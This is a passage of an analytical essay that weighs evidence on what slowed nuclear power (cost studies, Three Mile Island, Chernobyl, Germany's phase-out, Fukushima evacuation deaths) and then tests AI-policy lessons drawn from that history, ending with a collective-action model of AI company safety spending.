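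*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) splits the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase in cost came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The government database that supplied the figures listed several causes, including proliferating safety rules, constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

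The same team looked more closely at the containment building and attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with the work, about 30 percent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to declining performance on site. These shares depend on the researchers' judgement about how to classify each change. The building's direct costs were only 3 or 4 percent of the cost of a plant, so the split may not hold for the rest of the plant.

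One of their findings does point to Three Mile Island. Workers on nuclear sites began installing steel and concrete much more slowly between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident. Over the whole period, their speed fell five or six times as fast as in construction generally. But in interviews from the time, craft workers described losing 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools and materials, working in overcrowded areas or getting in the way of other crews. Either new rules or bad management can cause these problems.

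Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to divide the blame among the parties. They compared two government cost models of the same large reactor entering service in 1987. The well-run project took 72 months and cost $1.46 billion before interest, while the typical one took 98 months and cost $2.53 billion. With interest at 4 percent, the typical project cost $1.31 billion more. Their model assigns the difference as follows:

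| Party | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 41% | 28% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 19% |
| Regulator | 22% | 13% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 40% |

The regulator's 22 percent is too high if utilities were at fault for starting with unfinished designs, because the model attributes all the resulting rework to the regulator. It also understates what regulation cost overall, because both projects had to follow the rules in force in 1987, so the comparison leaves out any rule that made every plant more expensive.

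None of these figures measures the effect of risk discussion, which is only one reason regulators write rules. The NRC would have reacted to a burning cable room or a melted core even if no newspaper had mentioned either. Benson comes closer to isolating the effect of public opposition by comparing nuclear and coal plants, because many leading environmental thinkers of the 1970s preferred coal. In his data, reactors cost 21 percent more in a state one standard deviation more liberal than another. That is substantial, but the typical plant of 1987 cost 74 percent more than the well-run one under the same national rules. His method also misses any effect national opposition had on plants in every state.

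### Costs in other countries

If American politics drove costs up, costs should have followed a different pattern in other countries. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tested this in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), which covers 349 reactors. Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France and covered about a quarter of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. The new data included Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea (Reimers, *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, 2016). Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

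Their figures are overnight costs, which leave out interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that leaving out interest hides the cost of slow construction. They also argued that the study's data were selective and that it overlooked problems with the French figures. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues (2023) argued that its methods supported only narrower conclusions than it drew. "Cost escalation" can mean either that each new plant costs more than the last or that a single plant goes over budget during construction. A country can avoid the first problem and still have large overruns on individual plants.

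Leaving out interest helps in tracing why costs rose, though the critics are right that it is a real expense for a utility deciding whether to buy a reactor. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses the same data to show American overnight costs rising from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive later plants, in constant dollars. Because overnight costs exclude interest, high interest rates cannot have caused that rise directly. The rise was steepest among reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island, which suggests that the response to the accident added to costs that were already climbing.

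French costs rose too, but much less. France had no accident like Three Mile Island before or during its main building programme, and its government gave protesters few ways to obstruct a plant. Costs therefore seem to rise somewhat even where opponents have little power. Koomey and Hultman make the same point about Germany and Britain, where costs and delays also grew, although lessons from Three Mile Island could have affected rules abroad.

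The Asian record shows that costs can hold steady or fall. Costs in Japan were stable between 1980 and 2011, according to research that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, and since 1990 China, Japan and South Korea have all built reactors faster than the global median. According to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. Independent auditors have verified few of these countries' costs. Their governments also supported the industry consistently, so a comparison with the United States cannot separate the effect of weaker opposition from that of regular orders and experienced builders.

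### A counterfactual without Three Mile Island

Poberejsky and Gex make the boldest claim that fear caused the decline. They estimate that without the accident and the reaction to it, the United States would have about 200 more reactors, each about three times as powerful as today's.

They get the number of reactors from a synthetic control, which is a weighted mixture of other countries that the researchers choose to resemble the United States before the accident:

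effect of accident = actual US reactors − Σ (weight of country × its reactors)

If the mixture matches the United States up to 1979, any later gap is supposed to be the accident's effect. By 2020 the mixture had 284 reactors and the United States had 96, a gap of 188.

The mixture only roughly matches the United States before 1979. In 1970 it had 49 reactors and the United States had 78. The choice of countries is a bigger problem. Poberejsky and Gex say that using Belgium, Spain and Sweden would contaminate the comparison, because they too had curtailed construction. They name France, Japan and the Soviet Union, which all kept building, as the most notable members of the control group. A country that stopped building will always look unusual when compared with countries that continued.

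The method also attributes to the accident the effects of everything else that set the United States apart after 1979, including its surplus of power stations and its newly competitive electricity market. Poberejsky and Gex answer that demand cannot have been the cause, because 94 reactors were under construction at the time of the accident. But utilities had ordered those reactors years earlier. The number of reactors kept rising long after orders had collapsed, which makes 1979 look like the turning point even though the break came in 1974.

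Poberejsky and Gex base their claim about reactor size on patents. They looked at the subclass "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" in the international classification of nuclear patents. Inventors received about 250 patents a year in this subclass before the accident, but only about 30 in 1980. Using the other nuclear subclasses, which showed no such collapse, as a control group, they estimate that the accident led to about 340 fewer patents worldwide. They then compared patents with the size of new reactors over 65 years and found that each extra patent in this subclass was associated with about 7 more megawatts per reactor. Adding back the missing patents gives a typical new reactor of about 4,000 megawatts in 2020, compared with an actual figure of about 1,200.

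This part of the argument fails. The patent subclass it uses mostly covers devices such as batteries that run on radioactive isotopes, while reactors and nuclear power plants have their own subclasses. The paper's own regression shows no relationship between reactor patents and reactor size. The link it did find probably reflects two series that both rose until the late 1970s and then levelled off, a pattern that easily occurs by chance in yearly data. France, Japan and China kept building reactors but never came close to 4,000 megawatts, and the largest reactors in the world today are under half that size. A core that large would also give off about three times as much decay heat after a shutdown.

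The headline results depend heavily on the giant reactors. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the counterfactual fleet would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2020. With more reactors of ordinary size, their estimates fall to 1.2 million deaths and 31 billion tonnes. These lower figures still assume that the accident alone stopped the other 188 reactors.

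### Chernobyl and the fossil-fuel lobby

In a preliminary draft, Makarin and colleagues study a later accident, Chernobyl, and a different way that fear could affect policy. They propose that the accident frightened the public and that the fossil-fuel industry used the opportunity to hold back nuclear power, a competitor.

They begin with the number of operating reactors in 34 countries and estimate how much more slowly it grew after April 1986:

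yearly change in reactors = country's usual rate + *b* × (1 if after Chernobyl, 0 if before)

For all 34 countries, *b* is −0.30, or about one reactor fewer per country every three years. It is −0.70 for the 15 democracies and close to zero for the other 19 countries. When the economists control for national income, the non-democracies also show a slowdown, but a much smaller one. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributed the difference to longer construction delays in democracies and found a larger slowdown in democracies with big fossil-fuel reserves.

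The American evidence covers more than 37,000 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. The economists compared each politician's votes at times when fossil-fuel companies had given them more or less money. Larger donations were associated with fewer pro-nuclear votes only after Chernobyl, and the change came almost entirely from close votes. Fossil-fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40 percent relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle, though that estimate barely meets a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The comparison of votes cannot rule out that donors gave to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

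Newspapers showed a similar pattern. In the months after the accident, papers that had relied more on fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles than other papers did. Papers with twice the share of fossil-fuel advertising published roughly a fifth more such articles. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy extra advertising, so the economists suggest that editors were protecting existing income. Alternatively, these papers may have served coal and oil towns, where readers had their own reasons to dislike nuclear power.

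The British evidence is the cleanest. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, and Chernobyl came a year after the miners had lost a long strike against a government that wanted to rely less on coal. After the accident, the sponsored members made 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than others did, a difference about six times the average for all members. They did not talk more about health or clean water, and members sponsored by other unions did not become more anti-nuclear in their speeches. The increase began only in 1987, as an election approached, which looks more like strategy than alarm. However, Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so the speeches show what the unions wanted but not whether they stopped any reactors.

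The argument is weak where it links this lobbying to the number of reactors. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, more than seven years before Chernobyl, and every reactor that opened between the accident and 2023 had been ordered by 1973. If a plant takes 12 years from order to opening, a collapse in orders in 1974 produces a collapse in openings in 1986. The paper counts operating reactors, so it cannot distinguish that delayed effect from a response to Chernobyl. It therefore does not show that Chernobyl "ended" nuclear construction in the United States, as the economist Alex Tabarrok concluded from it in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024). The American fleet also kept growing until 1990, not 1986 as the paper states.

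Worldwide, about 20 reactors a year came online in the 15 years before Chernobyl. Five years after the accident, the rate was about four a year. Slower growth in electricity demand also explains some of this drop. A study of the 70 largest countries, described by IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University in Sweden, found that from the 1960s to the 1980s nearly every rich or large country with fast-growing electricity use adopted nuclear power, unless it had very large fossil-fuel resources. By the 1990s, no such countries were left to adopt it. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, and any effect of that collapse would be included in the equation's estimate of Chernobyl's effect.

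The paper's best-known estimate is that the slowdown caused the loss of 318 million years of life. Makarin and colleagues multiply 0.301 missing reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors. Satellite data from 2001 to 2020 show that air in the nearest city became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened, and they use standard formulas to estimate that this saves about 816,000 years of life per plant. Multiplying that by 389 gives roughly the published total. A later abstract, in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), gives a higher total of 380 million.

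The economists say the figure "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after the accident, and they could not put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller industry may have avoided. There are two further reasons for caution. About 141 million of the life-years are American and depend on 173 reactors that no utility had ordered, but that the United States would have added if its earlier growth had continued. The calculation also multiplies the number of missing *reactors* by the benefit of a whole *plant*, and many plants have several reactors. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants by Poberejsky and Gex's count. At that ratio, correcting this mismatch alone would cut the total from 318 million life-years to about 185 million.

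### What can be blamed on fear

The clearest losses are finished plants that governments or voters refused to run. High construction costs cannot explain why Austria never opened Zwentendorf, why Italy closed plants after its 1987 referendum, or why Germany shut reactors that were working well, because the owners had already spent the money. In each case people were responding to the danger of accidents, and without that response the plants would probably have run for years.

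Risk discussion is also partly to blame for what happened to the 94 American reactors under construction in 1979, of which utilities finished 52 and abandoned 42. The drop in productivity and the jump in overnight costs are both consistent with a hurried tightening of the rules. But those rules followed a core melt, and the investigation found real faults. The public argument added pressure to act quickly and broadly, and nobody has measured how much of the cost that pressure accounts for. The available estimates attribute between a fifth and a third of the cost growth they cover to the regulator, and risk discussion was only one influence on the regulator's decisions.

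Fear contributed much less to the end of American reactor orders between 1974 and 1978. Most Americans still supported building more plants, electricity demand had fallen far below the forecasts, and utilities were cancelling coal plants too. Earlier disputes had lengthened licensing and made reactors a riskier purchase, so fear may have affected which projects utilities dropped first. But it is hard to believe that a calmer public would have persuaded them to keep ordering plants they did not need. We cannot tell from the evidence whether they would have started ordering again in the 1990s with less controversy and lower costs.

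Economic weakness also made opposition more effective. A governor could more easily refuse to help open Shoreham when the region had electricity to spare, and a delay that would have been a nuisance in 1965 could ruin a utility in 1980. The interest formula shows why no one can neatly divide the damage between higher interest rates and delay. For a plant that needs 5 years to build at 4 percent interest, raising the rate to 12 percent adds 24 percent to the total cost, and stretching construction to 12 years adds 16 percent. Doing both adds 102 percent, far more than the two separate effects combined. An analyst could correctly calculate that the delay raised the cost by 16 percent, if it is counted first, or by 63 percent, if it is counted after the rise in interest rates.

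## What the slowdown cost and what it gained

Whether the slowdown did net harm depends on what generated the electricity instead and on which accidents the slowdown prevented by making reactors fewer or safer.

### Lives that reactors saved

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, imagined that fossil fuels had generated all the world's nuclear electricity between 1971 and 2009. For each country and year, the two climate scientists calculated

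deaths prevented = nuclear electricity × (death rate of replacement fuel − death rate of nuclear)

The death rates used, mostly from European data, were 28.7 per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear. By this method, nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. It had also prevented greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or nearly 8 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels over the period.

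The fossil-fuel death rates could be four times too high or too low, so the estimate runs from about half a million deaths to more than 7.5 million, the upper figure reported in World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*. The choice of replacement fuel matters even more. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor that ran at more than 65 percent of its capacity, and gas the others, which works out to 95 percent coal. Their 4,900 nuclear deaths imply about 66,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, so it is easy to try other mixtures:

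| Replacement for nuclear power | Deaths prevented, 1971–2009 |
|---|---|
| 95% coal, 5% gas (published estimate) | 1.84 million |
| Half coal, half gas | about 1 million |
| All gas | about 180,000 |

For most of the period, it is reasonable to assume that coal was the alternative to reactors. Coal plants resembled reactors in size, cost and running hours, while gas plants efficient enough to run around the clock became available only in the early 1990s, after utilities had built most of their reactors. M. V. Ramana told the National Academies workshop that the choice between nuclear power and fossil fuels is a false one, because other low-carbon sources exist. That objection is stronger today than it would have been in 1975, since even in the 2000s renewable sources other than hydropower supplied only 2 percent of the world's electricity. Sovacool and colleagues also criticized Kharecha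 and Hansen's analysis, and Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they had never assumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

Their total covers only reactors that existed, not those that utilities cancelled. At the same death rates, a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 80 percent of the time would prevent about 200 deaths a year if it replaced coal and about 20 if it replaced gas. The United States had a surplus of power stations in the late 1970s, but a finished reactor would still have prevented deaths, because reactors are cheap to run and its owner would have burned less coal. However, customers would have paid for a plant they did not need.

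The benefits of building more reactors also have to be weighed against construction costs. The most expensive American reactors cost about $10,000 per kilowatt more than the early ones, or $10 billion more for a 1,000-megawatt plant. If preventing a death is worth $7.9 million, a figure that economists have used for Germany, a reactor that replaces coal prevents enough deaths to cover this extra cost in about six years. One that replaces gas takes about 65 years. Both figures leave out interest and climate damage. Utilities might have saved more lives by spending the same money on cleaning up coal smoke. The estimate of 318 million life-years lost after Chernobyl doesn't account for such alternatives either, since it assumes that countries would have kept paying for hundreds more reactors.

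### What replaced Germany's reactors

Germany provides better evidence because it closed existing reactors for political reasons, not because of cost. It shut ten of its seventeen between 2011 and 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated the effect of closing them, using a machine-learning model trained on data about electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants. The model predicted each plant's hourly output with the reactors closed and with them still open, and the paper took the difference as the effect.

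The closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 more, net imports 10 and gas 8, and wholesale electricity prices rose by about 4 percent. Using each plant's reported emissions and earlier estimates of the harm done by European coal plants, the economists calculated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The yearly costs were:

| Effect of the closures | Billions of dollars a year |
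|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 a tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating and import costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 12.2 |

These numbers are uncertain. When the economists used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, they put the cost of deaths at $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. They preferred the higher figure because it covers more pollutants over a greater distance from the plants. The journal version of *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, which extends the data to 2019, puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimated that the whole phase-out caused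 5,800 avoidable deaths, or fewer than 500 a year over the twelve years to 2023.

All these estimates depend on what else Germany would have done. If the closures led it to build enough extra wind and solar power to supply 30 terawatt-hours a year, the total in the 2020 version falls from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Keeping the reactors open would also have required investing roughly €500 million in each. And the government could have closed coal plants first, so the deaths resulted from the order in which it closed plants as well as from its decision to give up nuclear power.

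Jarvis and colleagues also asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the policy. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have closed about ten years later, by 2032, and that an accident would cost $750 billion, the top estimate for Fukushima:

break-even probability = (21 years × $12 billion) / $750 billion ≈ 1/3

By one estimate they cite, the world has a 50 percent chance of an accident at least that bad every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its chance of such an accident over 21 years would be at most about 1 percent. Even at the lowest published cost of the closures, €3 billion a year, that chance would have to be about 9 percent for them to break even. A government could defend the closures only by giving a catastrophe far more weight than its expected cost, or by distrusting the estimates of accident risk. The history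 of the *Reactor Safety Study* gives some grounds for distrust, but the estimate would have to be nearly ten times too low.

### Soot and radiation on the same straight line

Most of the deaths in these studies are statistical, like the cancer deaths that LNT predicts from low doses of radiation. In their check against monitor readings, Jarvis and colleagues used a formula that amounts to

extra deaths = people exposed × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−*k* × extra pollution))

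When the extra pollution is slight, the last term is almost exactly *k* × extra pollution, so deaths rise in a straight line with no safe level. The value of *k* comes from European studies of more than 350,000 people, in which death rates were 7 percent higher for every extra 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. An extra tenth of a microgram would raise the death rate by about 0.14 percent, which is too little for any survey of the people living around one power plant to detect.

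Kharecha and Hansen treat radiation and coal smoke differently. They doubt that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model holds at the doses people received from reactor accidents, and suggest that their estimate of 4,900 nuclear deaths may be a hundred times too high. But they calculate coal deaths by multiplying a fixed death rate by the electricity generated, which assumes that harm from smoke stays proportional to exposure even at low concentrations. If harm is proportional to exposure for both hazards, coal is still hundreds of times deadlier than nuclear power per terawatt-hour. If low exposures do less harm than that for both, both death tolls should be lower.

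One reason to trust the line more for soot than for radiation is that researchers found the higher death rates among people breathing ordinary European air, and a power plant adds its smoke to air already at those levels. For radiation, they have to extend the line down from doses well above those most people receive.

### Japan after Fukushima

In the fiscal year after the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear generation fell by 63 percent and its fossil-fuel generation rose by 26 percent. Electricity became more expensive. According to Jarvis and colleagues' summary, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that people responded by using less energy, which caused substantial increases in deaths during very cold weather. This finding doesn't depend on any assumption about low-level pollution, though it does assume that prices would have stayed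 lower if the reactors had kept running. The government might also have avoided some of the deaths by helping people with their heating bills. Deaths from pollution are additional to these. Spencer Weart told the National Academies workshop that shutdowns around the world after Fukushima had contributed to an estimated 30,000 premature deaths.

The evacuation killed people more directly. On 12 March 2011 the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. In April it told people in other contaminated areas to leave within a month if they would otherwise receive at least 20 millisieverts in a year. On the linear model, that dose carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of fatal cancer. More than 150,000 people moved. According to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, more than 50 hospital patients died during the journey or soon afterwards,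 from causes such as hypothermia and kidney failure, without having received excessive radiation.

*Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals* (Igarashi, Tagami and colleagues, 2018) followed a group of patients whom rescuers had moved to one hospital in the second half of March 2011. By the end of the year, 48 percent had died. The patients were already seriously ill, so some would have died anyway. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) had a better comparison, because it used records going back five years for 715 residents of five nursing homes. After the evacuation, residents died at about 2.7 times the earlier rate.

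Another study of nursing homes, *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, estimated that evacuation took away 11,000 person-days of life. Radiation would have taken away between 27 and 5,800 person-days in the alternatives it considered. Staying would have been safer only if nurses, food and medicine had remained available, or if officials had taken time to arrange a careful move.

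Japan's Reconstruction Agency, in *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 2,350 disaster-related deaths in Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025, including 2,112 people over 65. The count covers the whole prefecture, including people who had fled the earthquake and tsunami. Miyagi and Iwate, which the tsunami also devastated, recorded 932 and 472, so the nuclear evacuation probably accounts for many of Fukushima's deaths but not all. "Disaster-related death" is also a legal category, as a speaker explained in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*. Families have to apply for it, and local committees decide without a uniform standard.

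Nuclear power shares the blame for these deaths with exaggerated fear, because nobody would have evacuated if there had been no reactor. On 12 March officials did not know how much radiation the plant would release. The April order is easier to criticise, because it used a limit of 20 millisieverts, the strictest in the range of 20 to 100 that international advice allowed.

### Safer reactors, and older ones

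American critics of nuclear power can claim some credit for making it safer. *After Three Mile Island*, an article in The Nation, a left-wing magazine sympathetic to the critics, describes how activists learned enough engineering and law to identify faults in particular plants, and how some later became regulators. After the 1979 accident, the NRC hired 146 inspectors and trained them more strictly, and Congress raised the penalties for breaking safety rules. The industry became better organised and more open, partly to avoid harsher regulation. But by one estimate the magazine cites, the new regime eliminated more than 90 percent of the profits that owners could expect from plants already running.

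The operating record also improved. According to the Energy Information Administration, the average American reactor produced 56 percent of its maximum output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. A plant that rarely breaks down gives its operators fewer emergencies to mishandle, although an owner could also raise output by putting off repairs. The absence of another core melt is weak evidence that safety improved, because at the rate the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated, the expected number of melts since the accident would be only about 0.25 even without any improvements.

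It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from public pressure. The clearest case is the stricter standard for emergency cooling, which followed hearings that critics forced before any large reactor had melted. The reforms of 1979 and 1980 followed an accident, and engineers would have learned from it anyway, though perhaps less thoroughly without Congress and the press watching. Most of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when, by The Nation's account, a Republican Congress pressed the NRC to be more lenient and the agency's fines fell sharply. Owners may have benefited from earlier training and repairs, but they also had a commercial reason to keep their plants running.

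Opposition to new reactors also, perversely, left the United States dependent on old ones. Utilities ordered nearly all of today's American reactors by 1973. Suppose a new reactor is one-tenth as likely to melt down as an old one. Replacing 100 old reactors with 100 new ones would cut the risk of a meltdown by 90 percent, while adding 100 new ones to the old fleet would raise it by 10 percent. Utilities might well have kept their old plants anyway, since they had already paid for them, so building more reactors might not have reduced the risk.

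### The balance

A rough calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose that American utilities had finished all 124 of the reactors they cancelled and run each for 40 years, or about 5,000 reactor-years. Suppose also that every core melt killed 60,000 people, the highest of the Chernobyl estimates given earlier:

| Effect of the 124 reactors over 40 years | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Pollution deaths prevented if they replaced coal | about 1 million |
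| Pollution deaths prevented if they replaced gas | about 95,000 |
| Accident deaths at one melt in 20,000 reactor-years | about 15,000 |
| Accident deaths at one melt in 2,800 reactor-years | about 105,000 |

The cancelled reactors would have caused more deaths than the plants used instead only if they had replaced gas, melted down as often as the world's reactors have, and done as much harm each time as the worst estimate for Chernobyl. That last assumption is far too pessimistic for reactors with containment buildings, so the slowdown very probably caused more deaths than it prevented. Its financial effect is less clear, because many of the cancelled plants would have been extremely expensive.

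Those who warned of the danger deserve blame for only part of this loss. Weak demand and high costs explain most of the cancellations before 1979, and the warnings also led to repairs. Closing working reactors, as Germany did, is much harder to defend, because the owners had already paid for them and coal supplied much of the replacement power.

The people who warned about nuclear power in the 1970s knew that coal smoke was unhealthy, but they had far less evidence than we have now of how many people it killed. Kharecha and Hansen took their death rates from a study published in 2007, and the European research on fine particles that Jarvis and colleagues used appeared in 2014. Even now, Deschenes points out in *Out of phase*, it is hard to trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant, whereas everyone can see a nuclear accident. In 2015, four years after the first closures,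 81 percent of Germans still supported the phase-out.

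## Four lessons drawn for AI, tested against the nuclear record

People who argue about AI policy draw at least four lessons from this history. No government could follow all of them at once, and each depends on a claim about what happened to nuclear power.

| Lesson for AI | What must be true of nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Loud warnings lead to overregulation and lost benefits | Fear produced rules that did little good and stopped a technology people would otherwise have bought |
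| Neglecting safety leads to an accident that discredits the technology | Accidents ruined a healthy industry, and more care would have prevented them |
| An accident opens a window for regulation, so proposals should be ready | Accidents changed policy, and people with proposals ready got what they wanted |
| A society can decline a profitable technology | Reactors would have paid for themselves, and countries gave them up anyway |

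### Loud warnings and overregulation

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) claims that people invented the precautionary principle, the idea that society should restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe, to stop civilian nuclear power. He calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He sees talk of "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as part of the same sixty-year campaign against technology. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so more people will die if its development is slowed. The manifesto has no citations, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies.

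Adam Thierer, a researcher at a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a more qualified argument in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. He accepts precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". He calls nuclear power the "ultimate example" of an industry that regulators stopped over harms well short of that standard, and he compares it with proposals to limit the computing power of AI systems. His test is so strict that regulators could hardly have restricted reactors at all under it, because a reactor disaster was never highly probable by any official estimate. The test gives little guidance on AI, because people disagree about how probable a catastrophe is.

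The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to start the debate about existential risk from AI, has also worried that people could become too afraid of AI. In November 2023 he told UnHerd, an online magazine, that alarm might "overshoot" and end in a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He thought this unlikely, but less unlikely than he had a year earlier, and he still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was. The Daily Beast's headline, *Nick Bostrom and AI Doomers Admit They’re Going Too Far*, goes well beyond what he said. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, describes his main points as mostly neither new nor controversial. Bostrom did not mention nuclear power, but people who cite it in debates about AI have this kind of permanent halt in mind.

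The economist John Cochrane (2021) offers better historical evidence than any of them. He draws on a review of Jack Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, which compares construction costs across countries. American costs rose sharply in the 1970s, while South Korean costs did not. By Devanney's account, South Korea could still build plants for about $2.50 a watt in 2013, roughly a quarter of the cost of the most expensive American plants. Cochrane concludes that "regulation killed this industry."

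The comparison shows that reactors need not be as expensive as American ones became, but it doesn't show how much American rules were to blame, because South Korea also had regular orders and steady government support. Low costs didn't guarantee growth either. South Korea was aiming to get 60 percent of its electricity from reactors, but the share stalled at about 30 percent after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

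Andreessen also overlooks that the United States did not need all the planned capacity. He regrets that it never built the 1,000 plants that President Nixon called for by 2000. Even in 2016, about 500 large reactors, half the number Nixon proposed, could have met average American demand.

Some people who dislike regulation as much as Andreessen does are unimpressed by nuclear power. The American Institute for Economic Research, which favours free markets, calls nuclear power's record "long on promises and short on performance" and blames the technology's complexity as well as government policy (AIER 2026). It wants to end subsidies for the industry and repeal the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* attributes nuclear power's decline in America chiefly to "unfavorable economics and poor regulation", and argues that nuclear advocates exaggerate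 the role of public anxiety.

The economist John Quiggin (2023) thinks Andreessen chose the wrong technology to celebrate. The world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as its entire nuclear capacity. Panels run at full output for far fewer hours than reactors, so 400 gigawatts of them generate about as much electricity as 70 gigawatts of reactors. That is still far more than the nuclear industry was adding, because new reactors had barely kept pace with closures. Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) accepts that nuclear power had great promise but argues that many of the ideas Andreessen calls enemies help technology progress.

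The nuclear record supports a narrower lesson than Andreessen's or Thierer's. Fear closed working plants in Germany and Italy, but it was not the main reason American utilities stopped ordering reactors. Italy comes closest to Bostrom's permafrost. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and in 2011, just after Fukushima, 94 percent of voters rejected a plan to return to it. But other countries kept building, and most Americans now favour nuclear power again.

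### Neglected safety and a ruinous accident

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also favors rapid AI progress but treats an accident as the greater threat. It argues that a single disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against reactors. It therefore calls the government's reported plan to dismantle its AI Safety Institute a "self-inflicted wound". It supports modest precautions to avoid a backlash, but opposes heavy regulation based on speculative fears.

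They cite statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, they add, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before it. Comparisons like these can make an accident look more powerful than it was. American utilities ordered 36 reactors a year from 1972 to 1974 and about 3.25 a year from 1975 to 1978, so

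fall in yearly orders before the accident = 1 − 3.25/36 ≈ 91%

Reactors are ordered before they are built, so much of the later drop in American construction would have happened without any accident. CNAS also points out that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed more nuclear power by 1984. That was five years after Three Mile Island, and most of the support lost in the first weeks after the accident had returned within months.

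Other cases fit the lesson better, including the German and Italian closures and some of the half-built American reactors that utilities abandoned after 1979.

More care would also plausibly have prevented Three Mile Island, since the NRC had neglected the *Reactor Safety Study*'s warnings about small leaks and human error. Acting early would have been cheaper too.

Companies may not pay for prevention unless they are told to, even if it is worthwhile. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article from October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj describes the largest AI companies as "hostages of one another", because recklessness at one puts pressure on the others to follow, and an accident at one could damage them all.

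Suppose there are five companies, and an accident at any one of them would cost each of the five $100 billion. A safety measure costs a company $2 billion and lowers that company's chance of causing an accident by one percentage point.

value to the company that pays = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

value to all five companies = 5 × $1 billion = $5 billion

No company would pay $2 billion for a benefit of $1 billion. Yet if all five adopted the measure, each would pay $2 billion and receive $5 billion in benefits.

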